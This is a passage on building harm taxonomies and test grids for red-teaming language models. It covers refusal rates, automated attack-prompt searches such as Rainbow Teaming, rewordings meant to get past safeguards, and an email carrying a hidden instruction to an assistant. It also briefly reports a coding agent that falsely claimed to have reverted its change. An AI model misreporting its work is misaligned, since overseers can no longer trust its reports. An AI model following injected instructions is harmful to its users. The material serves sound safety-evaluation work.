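*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how totals can hide large differences between specific harms. It measured how often 22 models refused 5,694 prompts spread over the leaves of the AIR tree. Claude 3 Sonnet, which like the other models is now long out of date, refused 89% of all requests, the joint highest rate. For automated decision-making, one of the 45 categories at the third level, it refused 70%. Within that category, it refused over 90% of requests to decide on someone's insurance eligibility, but under 20% of requests to decide on housing or employment.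 A company planning to use the model to screen job applicants would have learned little about that risk from either the overall rate or the category rate.

Dividing a taxonomy finely by topic does not make up for a crude harm criterion. Zeng and colleagues' general scoring rule counts detailed help with a risky request as a failure, even if the response includes an ethical disclaimer. Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries, so a test like this would count most of their medical advice as a failure. Correct and fatal advice about insulin would receive the same score, even if the medical category were split into fifty smaller ones.

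Keeping the same categories between tests lets a team track changes over time. Zeng and colleagues compared four successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the risks named in OpenAI's policies and found that the average refusal rate fell from above 60% to below 40%. OpenAI removed military uses from its list of specified risks in January 2024, and the newer versions refused fewer than 10% of requests in that category. If the test's categories had followed OpenAI's current policy, this one would have been dropped and the test would not have measured the low refusal rate.

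MLCommons likewise kept AILuminate's hazard taxonomy for its draft jailbreak benchmark, to measure how far a system's performance fell under attack. AILuminate's grades are less stable than its hazard categories because they are relative to a reference system, which is likely to improve. A chatbot could drop from Good to Fair even if its responses stayed the same, so the underlying percentages are better for comparing years.

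All these conveniences depend on giving each item one place in the tree. Whatever citation order the designer chooses, this separates cases that are alike in some other respect, such as the user's age. Vidgen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were considering a faceted taxonomy for future versions, but version 1.0 still assigned each prompt to a single hazard.

### The chance of finding a failure in one leaf

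Suppose a red team has 1,200 prompts and a tree with twelve categories of ten leaves each, or 120 leaves in all. An even split puts ten prompts in each leaf. The model has a single weakness, in the leaf for advice about stopping prescribed medicines, where 5% of prompts produce a dangerous reply. If the prompts are independent draws from all those that belong in the leaf, and the judge makes no mistakes, the chance that *n* prompts reveal at least one failure is

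P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Prompts in the leaf | Chance of finding the failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

With ten prompts, the team will probably miss the weakness. To have a 95% chance of catching it, whichever leaf it is in, the team would need 59 prompts per leaf, or 7,080 in all, nearly six times its budget.

Now suppose the tree stops at the twelve categories, and the prompt writers are told only to produce 100 prompts on medical advice. If they happen to write ten about stopping a medicine, the chance is still 40%, because having a leaf makes no difference by itself. But writers tend to produce what comes to mind, perhaps overdoses and miracle cures, and might write only two prompts about stopping a medicine. The chance then falls to 10%. They might just as easily be fascinated by the subject and write thirty. A quota for each leaf guards against neglect,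 which matters most for harms that nobody on the team finds interesting.

A team that has no idea where the weakness lies does best to split its prompts evenly, because each extra prompt in a leaf adds less to the chance of detection than the one before. The first adds five percentage points, the tenth about three, and the fifty-ninth about a quarter of a point. But teams usually know that some harms are worse than others. This team could put 59 prompts in each of the ten most serious leaves, using 590, and divide the remaining 610 among the other 110 leaves, which would get five or six each. The chance of finding a similar weakness in any one of those 110 would drop from 40% to about 25%. That seems a reasonable trade-off if the ten leaves include the harms that kill people.

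The weakness would barely show in the category's total. Only ten of the 100 medical advice prompts are in the faulty leaf, and a 5% failure rate on those ten gives an average of 0.5 failures per run. The expected failure rate is 0.5% for the category and about 0.04% for the whole test. In a single run, the category would most often show no failures, and otherwise usually one.

Ten prompts per leaf are too few to estimate a failure rate, so reporting by leaf does not solve the problem. If none of the ten produces a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. At the same confidence level, an AILuminate hazard with no failures in 1,000 prompts would have a rate below about 0.3%, but that rate is an average over everything under the heading.

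The leaves of the tree are therefore useful for distributing prompts and showing where a failure occurred, and the broader categories for reporting rates. If one of the ten prompts about stopping a medicine produces a dangerous reply, the team should write another fifty or a hundred prompts for that leaf before reporting how common the problem is.

### Where the arithmetic is too optimistic

Prompts in a leaf are seldom independent. AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per leaf, which would give a 60% chance of finding a weakness that appears in 5% of prompts if they were independent. But Zeng and colleagues wrote five to ten base prompts for each leaf, then reworded them in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, so the 18 prompts come from about six base prompts. If every rewording got the same result as its original, the chance would be 26%. The real figure presumably lies between the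 two, since the rewordings were meant to get past safeguards that stopped the originals.

Small samples also make some differences between leaves look more certain than they are. Zeng and colleagues point out that Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request about network intrusion but only half of those about spear phishing, which is fraud by personalised message. With 18 independent prompts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 29% to 71%, and related prompts widen that range. The study also covers 6,908 combinations of model and leaf, so a search for striking contrasts would find some by chance. The gap in Claude 3 Sonnet's decisions about insurance and employment is too wide to dismiss as chance.

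The problem is more serious when the weakness is narrower than the leaf. The AIR tree's quota for medical and pharmaceutical advice doesn't ensure that anyone asks about insulin. If one medical prompt in fifty concerned stopping insulin, a set of 18 would have only a 30% chance of including one. The chance would be lower still if the prompt also had to come from a sixteen-year-old girl or be written in Hindi. Dividing the leaf by type of medicine would help, but only if the team also wrote enough prompts to fill the new leaves.

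Finer leaves also bring more criteria to check. Zeng and colleagues gave their language-model judge separate instructions for each of the 314 leaves. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They contrast this with 0.69 in earlier work that used the same instructions for every category, although the two figures come from different studies. But the human check covered 78 prompts, so the judge's labels were compared with a person's for at most a quarter of the leaves.

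A figure for how much of a taxonomy a benchmark covers means little without knowing which level was counted. Zeng and colleagues report that SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covers 32 of the 45 categories (71%) at the third level of the AIR tree, which they chose as a compromise between breadth and detail. Four prompts would be enough to cover every category at the top level, but covering every leaf category would take at least 314.

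### Broad and specific instructions

The calculation above also assumes that attackers do equally well whether their brief names a broad category or a leaf. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of that choice in a controlled experiment. They took instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each set for three domains of harm at three levels of specificity. For physical harm, the broad version named only the domain, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version also mentioned making a particular poison at home.

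This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attack prompts from each, and an automated method refined them. The researchers tried the attacks on five target models with openly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each response from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success. The attack success rates were:

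| Domain | Broad | Intermediate | Specific | Harm named at the specific level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% | Reproducing a long passage from a novel |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% | Making a poison at home |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% | Injuring oneself with a knife |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% | |

For autonomy and physical harm, success fell with each step towards a more detailed brief. Success recovered at the specific level only for psychological harm, but by enough to raise the average. The combined figures therefore suggest that a brief should be either very broad or very specific, which the results for autonomy and physical harm do not support.

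Feffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the declines. First, naming a grave harm can trigger refusals that a vaguer request avoids. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, success for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either type of narrower instructions. Second, narrow instructions can leave an attacker with fewer promising things to try. For autonomy, success on one of the older Mistral models fell from 23.8% to 13.8% and then to 9.7% as the instructions narrowed.

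Both explanations are plausible, but the design cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the particular harm chosen, because each domain has only one harm at its specific level. Developers have good reason to guard against requests for poisons, and may have given less thought to advice about skipping insulin. If the researchers had chosen the insulin case, the figures for physical harm might have risen instead of falling. To measure the effect of specificity, they would need many specific harms from each domain, some well guarded against and some not.

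The large number of attempts does not remove this problem, because all the attempts at each level came from 15 sets of instructions, and prompts written from the same instructions are likely to resemble one another. The statistical model allowed for differences between domains, templates and targets, but not between the 45 individual sets, so it may make the effect of specificity look more certain than it is. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used it as a target. The patterns are therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both checks used the same choice of harms.

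The experiment also measured success rates, which differ from the number of distinct harms found. If 100 attempts under a broad brief produce 18 successes, all of them insults, and 100 attempts under more specific briefs produce 16, each a different kind of dangerous advice, the broad brief has the higher ASR but the developer learns far more from the specific ones. Attackers with a free choice may well drift towards whatever works, as crowdworkers did in the industry exercises that Feffer's group reviewed in 2024. Leaf quotas are meant to send attackers to categories where success is less likely, so a small ASR advantage for broad instructions is no reason to abandon them.

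Feffer and colleagues also compared how much the domain and the target model affect attack success. A typical shift between domains, of one standard deviation, multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a shift between target models. From an ASR of 17%, those shifts would lead to about 20% and 21%. They conclude that the choice of domain matters nearly as much as the choice of model, which is a useful warning to anyone comparing two models tested under different headings. But estimates of spread based on three domains and five targets are rough, and a wider range of targets, from unguarded to well defended, could make the choice of model look much more important.

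Instructions based on templates with definitions of harm had an ASR of 15.1%, against 18.7% for the others, which seems to count against taxonomies that define their terms. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may trigger refusals, but they did not compare instructions that differed only in whether they included one. Only the Meta and UK AI Security Institute templates contained definitions, and those templates were unusual in other ways. Meta's included directions to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep messages under about 30 words, while the institute's was more than twice as long as any of the others. The length of the instructions predicted success more strongly than their specificity did. The model that rewrote the templates also received a definition of the target harm in all 45 cases.

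All the success rates depend on a single judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the researchers acknowledge that a different judge could have produced completely different values. If Gemini was stricter about poisons than about self-harm, some of the difference between domains would come from the judge rather than the targets.

The attackers were also language models working from instructions written for people. A human tester given the heading "physical harm" might draw on personal experience, such as having a diabetic sister, or might spend the afternoon asking about bombs. Until someone runs the experiment with people, red teams could sensibly give some testers the broad heading and others the individual leaf categories, then count the distinct failures each group finds.

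## Faceted taxonomies and the testing of combinations

The name of a harm doesn't specify how an attacker asks for it, in what language, or who the user appears to be. A tree-shaped taxonomy can include these details only by splitting its categories further, so ten attack styles and four languages would turn "advice to stop a medicine" into forty categories. A faceted taxonomy keeps the details in separate lists and combines them, so ten harms and ten attack styles make a grid of 100 cells. The combinations matter because a safeguard may work against most requests for a harm and most uses of an attack style, but fail when the two are combined.

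### Searching a grid automatically

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, made such a grid the basis of an automated search. Their archive crosses ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the most effective found so far. The method adapts an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites and repeats four steps:

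1. The program picks a prompt at random from the archive and chooses a different cell as its target, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target cell, changing first the risk category and then the style.
3. If the new prompt differs enough from the old one, the program sends it to the model under test.
4. Another language model compares the response with the one that the target cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more unsafe response keeps the cell.

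After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the archived prompts drew unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% did from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now long out of date. The search did worse when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that an attack for one harm often works for another after small changes, which is a practical reason to search the whole grid together.

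The 92% counts only the best prompt in each cell, after the search has discarded the rest. It means roughly that the search found a prompt that worked in 92 cells out of 100, not that 92% of attempts succeeded. A cell where one prompt in twenty succeeds can look the same as a cell where nearly all of them do. A developer can therefore use the archive to find weak spots, but not to estimate how often the model fails.

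The cell labels also need careful reading, because they show only what the rewriting model was supposed to write. The program chooses the target cell beforehand and does not classify the finished prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues measured success in two ways. One measure used GPT-4 and counted any unsafe response, whatever its category. The other used the classifier Llama Guard and counted only responses that violated the category assigned to the prompt. Under the GPT-4 measure, a prompt in the self-harm row could count as a success if the response contained an insult. The two measures gave similar overall results, but only the Llama Guard measure supports a claim about a particular row.

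A later method, *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025), lets each cell of the archive keep every prompt that scores above a threshold. Against Ministral 8B, it collected about 10,400 distinct prompts where the original method kept 100, with similar variety in wording. A developer can then see whether the model has one weakness or several within a cell. When Dang's group ran the original method for comparison, it succeeded with 54% of its prompts against Ministral 8B in one test, and with under 3% against Gemma 2 9B in another. These figures are far below the 90% or more that Samvelyan's group reported, but Dang's group used other target models, a different judge and half as many rounds. Even with much the same grid, the share of cells in which an attacker succeeds depends heavily on how the attacker searches.

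*T-MAP* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Its archive crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles. As a baseline, the researchers had a language model write one prompt for each of the 64 cells, without any search. These prompts filled the grid, but the agent carried out the full harmful action in under 2% of cases, compared with 58% for the prompts found by T-MAP's search. A report that every cell has been tested therefore means little unless it also describes how much effort went into the testing.

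### Random instructions for human testers

People can work through a grid too. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind in which 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. For each conversation, a program wrote the instructions by filling in a template with random values. The instructions named a rule for the tester to make the chatbot break, a level of adversariality (low, medium or high), and a use case such as looking up information. The tester then chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target, chosen from four races, three genders and eight combinations of the two, such as Black women.

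Random assignment keeps testers from returning to the attacks they know best. It also makes differences between groups easier to interpret. If testers chose for themselves, they might attack one group more aggressively than another, and that alone could cause a difference in failures between them. Random instructions should make the levels of adversariality and the use cases similar for every group, apart from chance.

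The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the groups, with shortfalls for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. STAR normally had members of the targeted group judge these conversations, but it could not recruit enough people from those three groups. Testing a combination can therefore depend on finding someone qualified to judge the results. For example, testing medical advice in Hindi would require a clinician who reads Hindi.

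Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether combinations of race and gender mattered, by adding terms for the combinations to a statistical model in which race and gender had separate effects. The added terms improved the model's fit for both hate speech (p = .004) and stereotypes (p = .016). Yet no single race or gender differed significantly from the others, so a team that tested race and gender separately could have concluded that the chatbot treated everyone alike.

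These p-values do not measure the size of the effect. Follow-up comparisons, which the researchers call exploratory, suggested an effect for some groups of non-white women but not others, so the result does not support a general claim about women of colour. The difference may also come from the judges. For 59% of these conversations, all the judges were members of the targeted group, and such judges reported violations more often than outsiders did. If Black women, for example, applied a stricter standard than Asian women, some of the interaction would come from the judges rather than the chatbot.

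Human testers can hold only so many instructions in mind. STAR limited them to five, and left out age, religion, disability and sexual orientation because more complex combinations would have overloaded testers. STAR also warns that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such constraints, and suggests giving them the random instructions as a starting point. That seems wise for the insulin case, since a diabetes nurse probably knows more about the questions frightened teenagers ask than any template could include.

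### Facets for describing failures

Facets can also organise the record of what went wrong. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, criticise flat lists of agent risks because they often mix concepts from different levels, which makes labels overlap and the diagnosis unclear. The developer's list of hate, minors, misinformation and cyberattack had the same fault. ATBench asks a separate question about each stage of a failure instead:

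| Facet | Question | Values | Insulin reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where did the risk enter? | 8 | The model's own error |
| Failure mode | What did the agent do wrong? | 14 | Gave inaccurate information |
| Harm | What was the consequence? | 10 | Physical harm |

The benchmark contains 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work, 497 of them unsafe, and tests whether other models can recognise and diagnose the failures. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, caught 87% of the unsafe records, though it also flagged many safe ones. It named the correct risk source for only 34% of the unsafe records, the correct harm for 30% and the correct failure mode for 14%. A single verdict of safe or unsafe would have hidden this gap. The gap matters because an engineer needs the diagnosis to decide whether to repair a tool, a filter or the model.

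The three facets make 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 cells, so the 497 unsafe records can occupy at most 44% of them. Li and colleagues sensibly report accuracy one facet at a time, and labelling errors are another reason to do so. Three graduate students labelled 50 of the records and matched the benchmark's final labels 85% of the time on both risk source and harm, and 67% on failure mode. If mistakes on the three facets were independent, a student would match all three labels for a record only about 48% of the time.

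ATBench gives each record one value per facet, so it can classify the insulin reply as physical harm or financial harm, but not both. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft use a more flexible scheme, which describes each finding by the system, the actor whom the red team imitates, the tactics and techniques, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the impact. In their example, a scammer hides an instruction in an email that an assistant will summarise for a user. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate instructions from data, and the impact might be stolen data or malicious software. One attack can have several weaknesses and several impacts, and the actor can be an ordinary user, so a record of the insulin reply can include the girl as the actor and both kinds of harm. Because one failure can have several impacts, the totals for each impact may add up to more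 than the number of failures.

Microsoft's team starts from impacts that could plausibly occur and works backwards to the ways of causing them, rather than using its scheme to test every combination. This concentrates effort on realistic cases but leaves many combinations untested.

### What a grid costs

A team that crosses ten harms, ten styles of asking, five age groups and four languages has 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 combinations to test. With 4,000 attempts, it could try each combination twice, which is too few to expose most weaknesses. At STAR's pace of about 12 minutes per conversation, the attacks alone would take people about 770 hours. In STAR, annotation took about as long as the attacks.

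The team need not analyse the cells one by one, however. Every attempt counts towards all four facets at once, so each pair of a harm and a style has 40 attempts, spread over the ages and languages. Now suppose that one of the ten styles is a plain question from someone with no bad intentions, and that the model always gives dangerous medical advice when the question is in Hindi. It never fails otherwise. The same ten failures then look very different depending on how the analyst groups the results:

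| Grouping | Number of groups | Attempts in each | Failure rate in the affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | 400 | 2.5% |
| Harm and language | 40 | 100 | 10% |
| Harm and style | 100 | 40 | 25% |
| Harm, style and language | 400 | 10 | 100% |

The chatbot would be safe for almost everyone but would endanger every Hindi speaker who asked it for medical advice in the most natural way. A hospital that saw only the first row might accept the 2.5% failure rate as a minor flaw spread across all users.

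A fault this complete is easy to spot once someone looks at the right combination, but partial faults are harder to spot. If the model failed on 30% of attempts in the affected group of ten and on 2% everywhere else, the affected group would show three or more failures about 62% of the time, but there would also be a 29% chance that at least one of the other 399 groups would reach three by chance. An analyst should therefore treat a suspicious combination as a lead and test it again with new prompts.

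Weidinger's group also notes that if a team wants a reliable figure for every combination of two facets, the number of attempts has to grow with the number of values in one facet multiplied by the number in the other. Adding a facet requires no extra attempts if it does not interact with the others, but teams usually add a facet because they do not know whether it does.

### Covering every pair

Software testers have long faced the same problem of having too many combinations to test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an application that must run with three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases. There are 72 possible configurations, but ten well-chosen tests can cover every pair of components, such as each browser with each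 database. Testers call such a set of tests a pairwise covering array.

The method relies on a pattern the NIST researchers found in ordinary software, where most of the failures they studied depended on only one or two settings. In a NASA application, 67% of the failures needed only one particular value to trigger them, and 93% needed no more than two. Across the systems they examined, no failure needed more than six. Pairwise testing can still miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and Kuhn and colleagues consider it insufficient for critical software.

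For the grid of 2,000 cells, a pairwise array needs only 100 prompts. It cannot need fewer, because ten harms and ten styles make 100 pairs and each prompt can include only one of those pairs. Across all four facets, each prompt covers six pairs. For example, a plain question about medicine from a sixteen-year-old in Hindi covers medicine with Hindi, medicine with the age group, Hindi with the age group, and each of the three with the plain style. Adding two facets of five values each would raise the number of cells to 50,000. The minimum for pairwise coverage would still be 100 prompts, although a working array might need somewhat more.

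Using fewer prompts leaves many larger combinations untested. In an array of 100 prompts, medical advice and the plain style appear together exactly once, in one of the four languages. If that language is chosen at random, the array has a 25% chance of including the faulty combination with Hindi. One prompt is also a weak test of any pair. A conventional program usually gives the same result for the same settings, but a cell in a harm grid contains countless possible prompts, and a chatbot may answer even the same prompt differently another time. A team would do better to run several arrays with different prompts and different combinations of three.

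In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) show that testing alterations separately can miss failures that appear when they are combined, though they studied errors rather than harm. They asked vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures, and tested each question with 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and all 400 combinations. In three of the four models, 21% to 29% of the questions that passed every separate test failed under at least one combination. One model named the right colour when the image was blurred and when the question contained scanning errors, but not when both happened. For the two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average would have made the problem look negligible.

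With 25 tests per question, pairwise arrays found 53% to 57% of the affected questions in the Qwen models. Trying the strongest alterations first found 65% to 68%, and an order based on the failures of other models found about 80%. A red team could likewise start with combinations that defeated earlier models, but it would need to reserve some attempts for the rest to reduce the risk of missing the same failures as earlier red teams.

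*RACC* (2026) proposes applying pairwise coverage to a model's internal representations by counting which pairs of safety-related concepts a set of prompts activates together. This avoids relying on the labels the prompt writer had in mind, but it can count only concepts that the researchers have identified.

### Dependent, impossible and missing combinations

Facets are often not independent, although counting their combinations this way assumes they are. Li's group calls ATBench's three dimensions orthogonal, yet one failure mode is "unauthorized information disclosure" and one harm is privacy harm, which the benchmark defines partly as unauthorised disclosure. An annotator who knows the first can usually guess the second. The 1,120 cells therefore distinguish fewer than 1,120 kinds of failure, and some will stay empty however many records the researchers add.

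Facets can also be correlated in actual use. Teenagers and pensioners ask about different illnesses, and a clinic in Lucknow will receive more questions in Hindi than one in Leeds. Testing every cell of the grid equally gives the wrong overall failure rate for real users unless the analyst weights each cell by how often people ask such questions.

Some combinations cannot occur. Kuhn and colleagues point out that text in a word processor cannot be both subscript and superscript. A chatbot without tools cannot choose a malicious tool, and an attack style that depends on misspelling words in Latin letters has no direct equivalent in Hindi script. Counting impossible cells lowers a coverage figure even though no test could fill them. They can also waste effort, because a search like Rainbow Teaming's, which favours cells where nothing has worked, would keep returning to them. According to *Combinatorial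 Testing*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, NIST's software lets testers exclude such combinations when it builds an array. Deleting a prompt after the array is built would be a mistake, because in the four-facet example it could remove five legitimate pairs along with the impossible one. Testers should also be slow to exclude a combination that merely seems unlikely.

A facet the designer leaves out is a worse problem, because testing within the grid cannot reveal it. Rainbow Teaming's two facets do not include language or the user's age, so an archive could be full of successful prompts that were all in English and from adults. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), on Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, lists five standard red-teaming benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench, that are entirely in English. STAR was also English-only.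 In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), each cell combines an attack strategy with an encoding. These labels help a defender group similar attacks, but a full archive would not show which harms anyone had tried to elicit.

The order in which an agent uses its tools is another facet, and its values are hard to list. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to email a weekly report to a client. The agent reads a document, looks up the contact, finds and exports a file, and sends it. Each step is allowed, but together they send an internal report outside the company. The paper separates ten harms from twelve contributing factors, but no cell in the resulting grid specifies a sequence of steps. Its simulated environment has 914 tools, which could form more than 600 trillion sequences of five.

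Jung's group links two tools only when the effect of one can satisfy a requirement of the other, and searches along those links. Harm occurred in 19% of its scenarios on average, compared with 11% and 3% for two earlier methods. The search also used 42% of the available tools, while the earlier methods used 14% and 24%. Linking tools this way is a promising way to avoid impossible combinations without listing them by hand, although more than half of the tools still went unused.

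*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by the compatibility of their text instead of using a fixed grid. New kinds of attack can then form groups that no designer anticipated. But prompts with similar wording can carry different risks. Two questions about skipping insulin, one from a girl of 16 and one from a woman of 60, might differ by a single number, and a method that compares their text would probably group them together.

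## Categories that overlap

Many red teams still work from a single list of harms rather than a faceted scheme, which gives each response several descriptions. Two items on the list often fit the same response. A team that lists medical advice, harm to minors and impersonation could put the insulin reply in any of the three categories. How the team handles the overlap affects the figures it reports, the prompts it writes next and the safeguard it repairs first.

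### How categories come to overlap

Hate and harassment overlap because some content is both. Suppose a chatbot writes a message threatening a user's colleague because of her religion. It is hate because it attacks her for a protected characteristic, and harassment because it threatens a particular person. Daily messages mocking her spelling would be harassment only, and an essay calling everyone of her religion vermin would be hate only.

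A reply can also belong to both the medical advice and self-harm categories. Ghosh and colleagues limit AILuminate's self-harm category to intentional acts, which would normally exclude the insulin reply. But the category covers disordered eating, and some people with type 1 diabetes skip insulin to lose weight. If the girl gives this as her reason, the reply falls under both categories. In version 1.0, a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable but doesn't excuse encouraging self-harm, so a judge who considered only the medical category might pass a reply that is unacceptable under the self-harm category. AILuminate's annotators should catch it, because they fail any response that is unacceptable in at least one category.

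Sometimes one category contains another. A review of the field, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), places hate speech inside both offensive and abusive language. On that view, a list with separate entries for hate and offensive language counts every hateful response twice. Hate speech in polite words is harder to fit into this scheme. In *THOS* (2023), a labelled collection of Twitter posts, about 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language. The two works may define "offensive" differently, since the review emphasises rudeness and the Twitter study focuses more on offensive words.

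A team can test whether one category contains another by looking for an example of the narrower category that falls outside the broader one. Neither "medical advice" nor "health misinformation" contains the other, although they sound similar and the insulin reply fits both. Correct dosing instructions without a disclaimer break AILuminate's rule on medical advice but are not misinformation, and a false story about a vaccine may not give any advice.

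Medical advice, harm to minors and impersonation overlap for another reason, which is that they are based on different principles, like the developer's list of four harms. Sharper definitions therefore cannot separate them. Labeling is difficult when, for example, a sixteen-year-old girl never mentions her age. The reply still endangers a minor, but a judge who sees only the transcript has no reason to label it as harm to minors. A red team can avoid this problem by recording which user each tester was playing.

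Other cases look like overlap because one record contains several acts. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examined 547 user-reported safety failures of AI coding tools. In one, a developer told the agent to add code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, falsely said it had reverted the change, and added a library that crashed the system. The study allowed several labels per incident but described its final taxonomy as mutually exclusive. These are compatible if each act has one category and an incident can contain several acts. Labelling the insulin reply sentence by sentence would also separate the claim to be a doctor from the advice to skip a dose, but both sentences would still be addressed to a minor.

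### Near-synonyms in abusive-language datasets

Researchers who study abuse on social media struggled with overlapping labels well before red teams did. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) found that one dataset treated racist and sexist remarks as a kind of insult, while another classed similar remarks as hate speech or derogatory language. Some messages that counted as hate speech in one dataset counted only as derogatory or offensive in two others.

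They proposed asking instead whether the abuse is directed at a specific person or entity, or at a general group, and whether it is explicit or implicit. The answers make a grid of four cells. Cyberbullying is always directed, while hate speech can be directed or general. The grid helps, but it does not separate hate from harassment. Its examples of explicit, directed abuse include both a plain personal insult and a string of ethnic and homophobic slurs. To tell these apart, an annotator would also need to ask whether the abuse concerns a protected characteristic.

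Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six datasets and found that they differed even on whether categories could overlap. One made hate speech and offensive language mutually exclusive, while another let racism and sexism overlap. A third, a set of Wikipedia comments, treated obscenity, insults and threats as subtypes of toxicity, yet 317 of its obscene comments and 301 of its insults had no "toxic" label. These are few among the roughly 16,000 comments with some negative label, but they show that annotators did not apply the hierarchy consistently.

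Fortuna and her co-authors also measured how similar the messages in different categories were. They represented each message's words as a list of numbers, averaged the lists for each category, and compared the averages. In the Wikipedia data, "insult" and "obscene" were very close, while "severe toxic" was surprisingly far from "toxic". One dataset's sexism category was closer to the Wikipedia toxicity category than to another dataset's misogyny category, although the definitions of sexism and misogyny were hard to tell apart.

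This method compares vocabulary and topic more than meaning. Insults and obscenities may look alike simply because people swear when they insult each other, and some of the distance between datasets may come from differences between Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia. Fortuna and colleagues advise researchers not to invent new categories for concepts that already have a name, which is sensible even if one gives the distances little weight.

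Definitions can also create overlap. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents the multilingual safety benchmark RabakBench, found the strongest overlap between physical violence and the more severe of its two levels of hate. That level is defined as harm or violence against protected groups, so the overlap was predictable from the definition. Most of the other categories were largely separable.

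### Counting the same hundred failures

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and finds 100 violating responses. Of these, 40 are both hate and harassment, 30 are only hate, and 30 are only harassment. The team then divides its next 1,000 prompts in proportion to the failures it reported.

| Reporting method | Hate | Harassment | Sum | Next 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label, hate takes priority | 70 | 30 | 100 | 700 hate, 300 harassment |
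| One label, harassment takes priority | 30 | 70 | 100 | 300 hate, 700 harassment |
| Multiple labels | 70 | 70 | 140 | 500 each |
| One merged category | – | – | 100 | 1,000, undivided |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. With one label per response, the priority rule alone decides whether hate looks more than twice as common as harassment or less than half as common. With multiple labels, the categories add up to 140 labels, but only 70 + 70 − 40 = 100 responses failed. The attack success rate is therefore 10%, although adding up the categories would wrongly give 14%.

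Single labels can also make a successful repair look harmful. Suppose hate takes priority, and the developer trains the model to stop attacking people for protected characteristics. The 30 responses that were only hateful become harmless, but the 40 that were both still threaten or bully someone, so they now count as harassment. Reported hate falls from 70 to 0 and reported harassment rises from 30 to 70, although the model harasses people as often as before. With multiple labels, reported hate would still fall to 0, but harassment would stay at 70.

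A single-label report can also hide an improvement. If the repair makes the model refuse all 70 hateful requests, it also prevents 40 cases of harassment. A single-label report would show harassment unchanged at 30, while a multi-label report would show it falling from 70 to 30.

The clearest report would list 30 failures as hate only, 40 as both and 30 as harassment only. These figures add up to 100, and a reader can work out every row of the table from them. This becomes unwieldy with more categories, since 14 categories allow 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 combinations of labels. A team could instead report the common combinations and the number of failures shared by each pair of categories.

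If a prompt that combines hate with harassment counts towards the quotas for both, 500 such prompts would fill two quotas of 500 without testing either harm alone. Setting separate minimums for hate alone, harassment alone and the two combined would prevent this.

### Priority rules and primary labels

For version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues aimed to make the hazard categories mutually exclusive and wrote rules for borderline cases. A violent sexual crime goes under sex-related crimes, or under child sexual exploitation if the victim is under 18. Encouraging someone to make a nerve agent goes under indiscriminate weapons, but encouraging someone to use one goes under violent crimes.

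Such rules make labels more consistent, but readers need to know them. The figure for violent crimes, for instance, leaves out rape. The rules also left some overlap, since mass violence and murder are subcategories of both violent crimes and hate. Vidgen's group acknowledges that some prompts, such as those about violent hate speech, could fit two categories.

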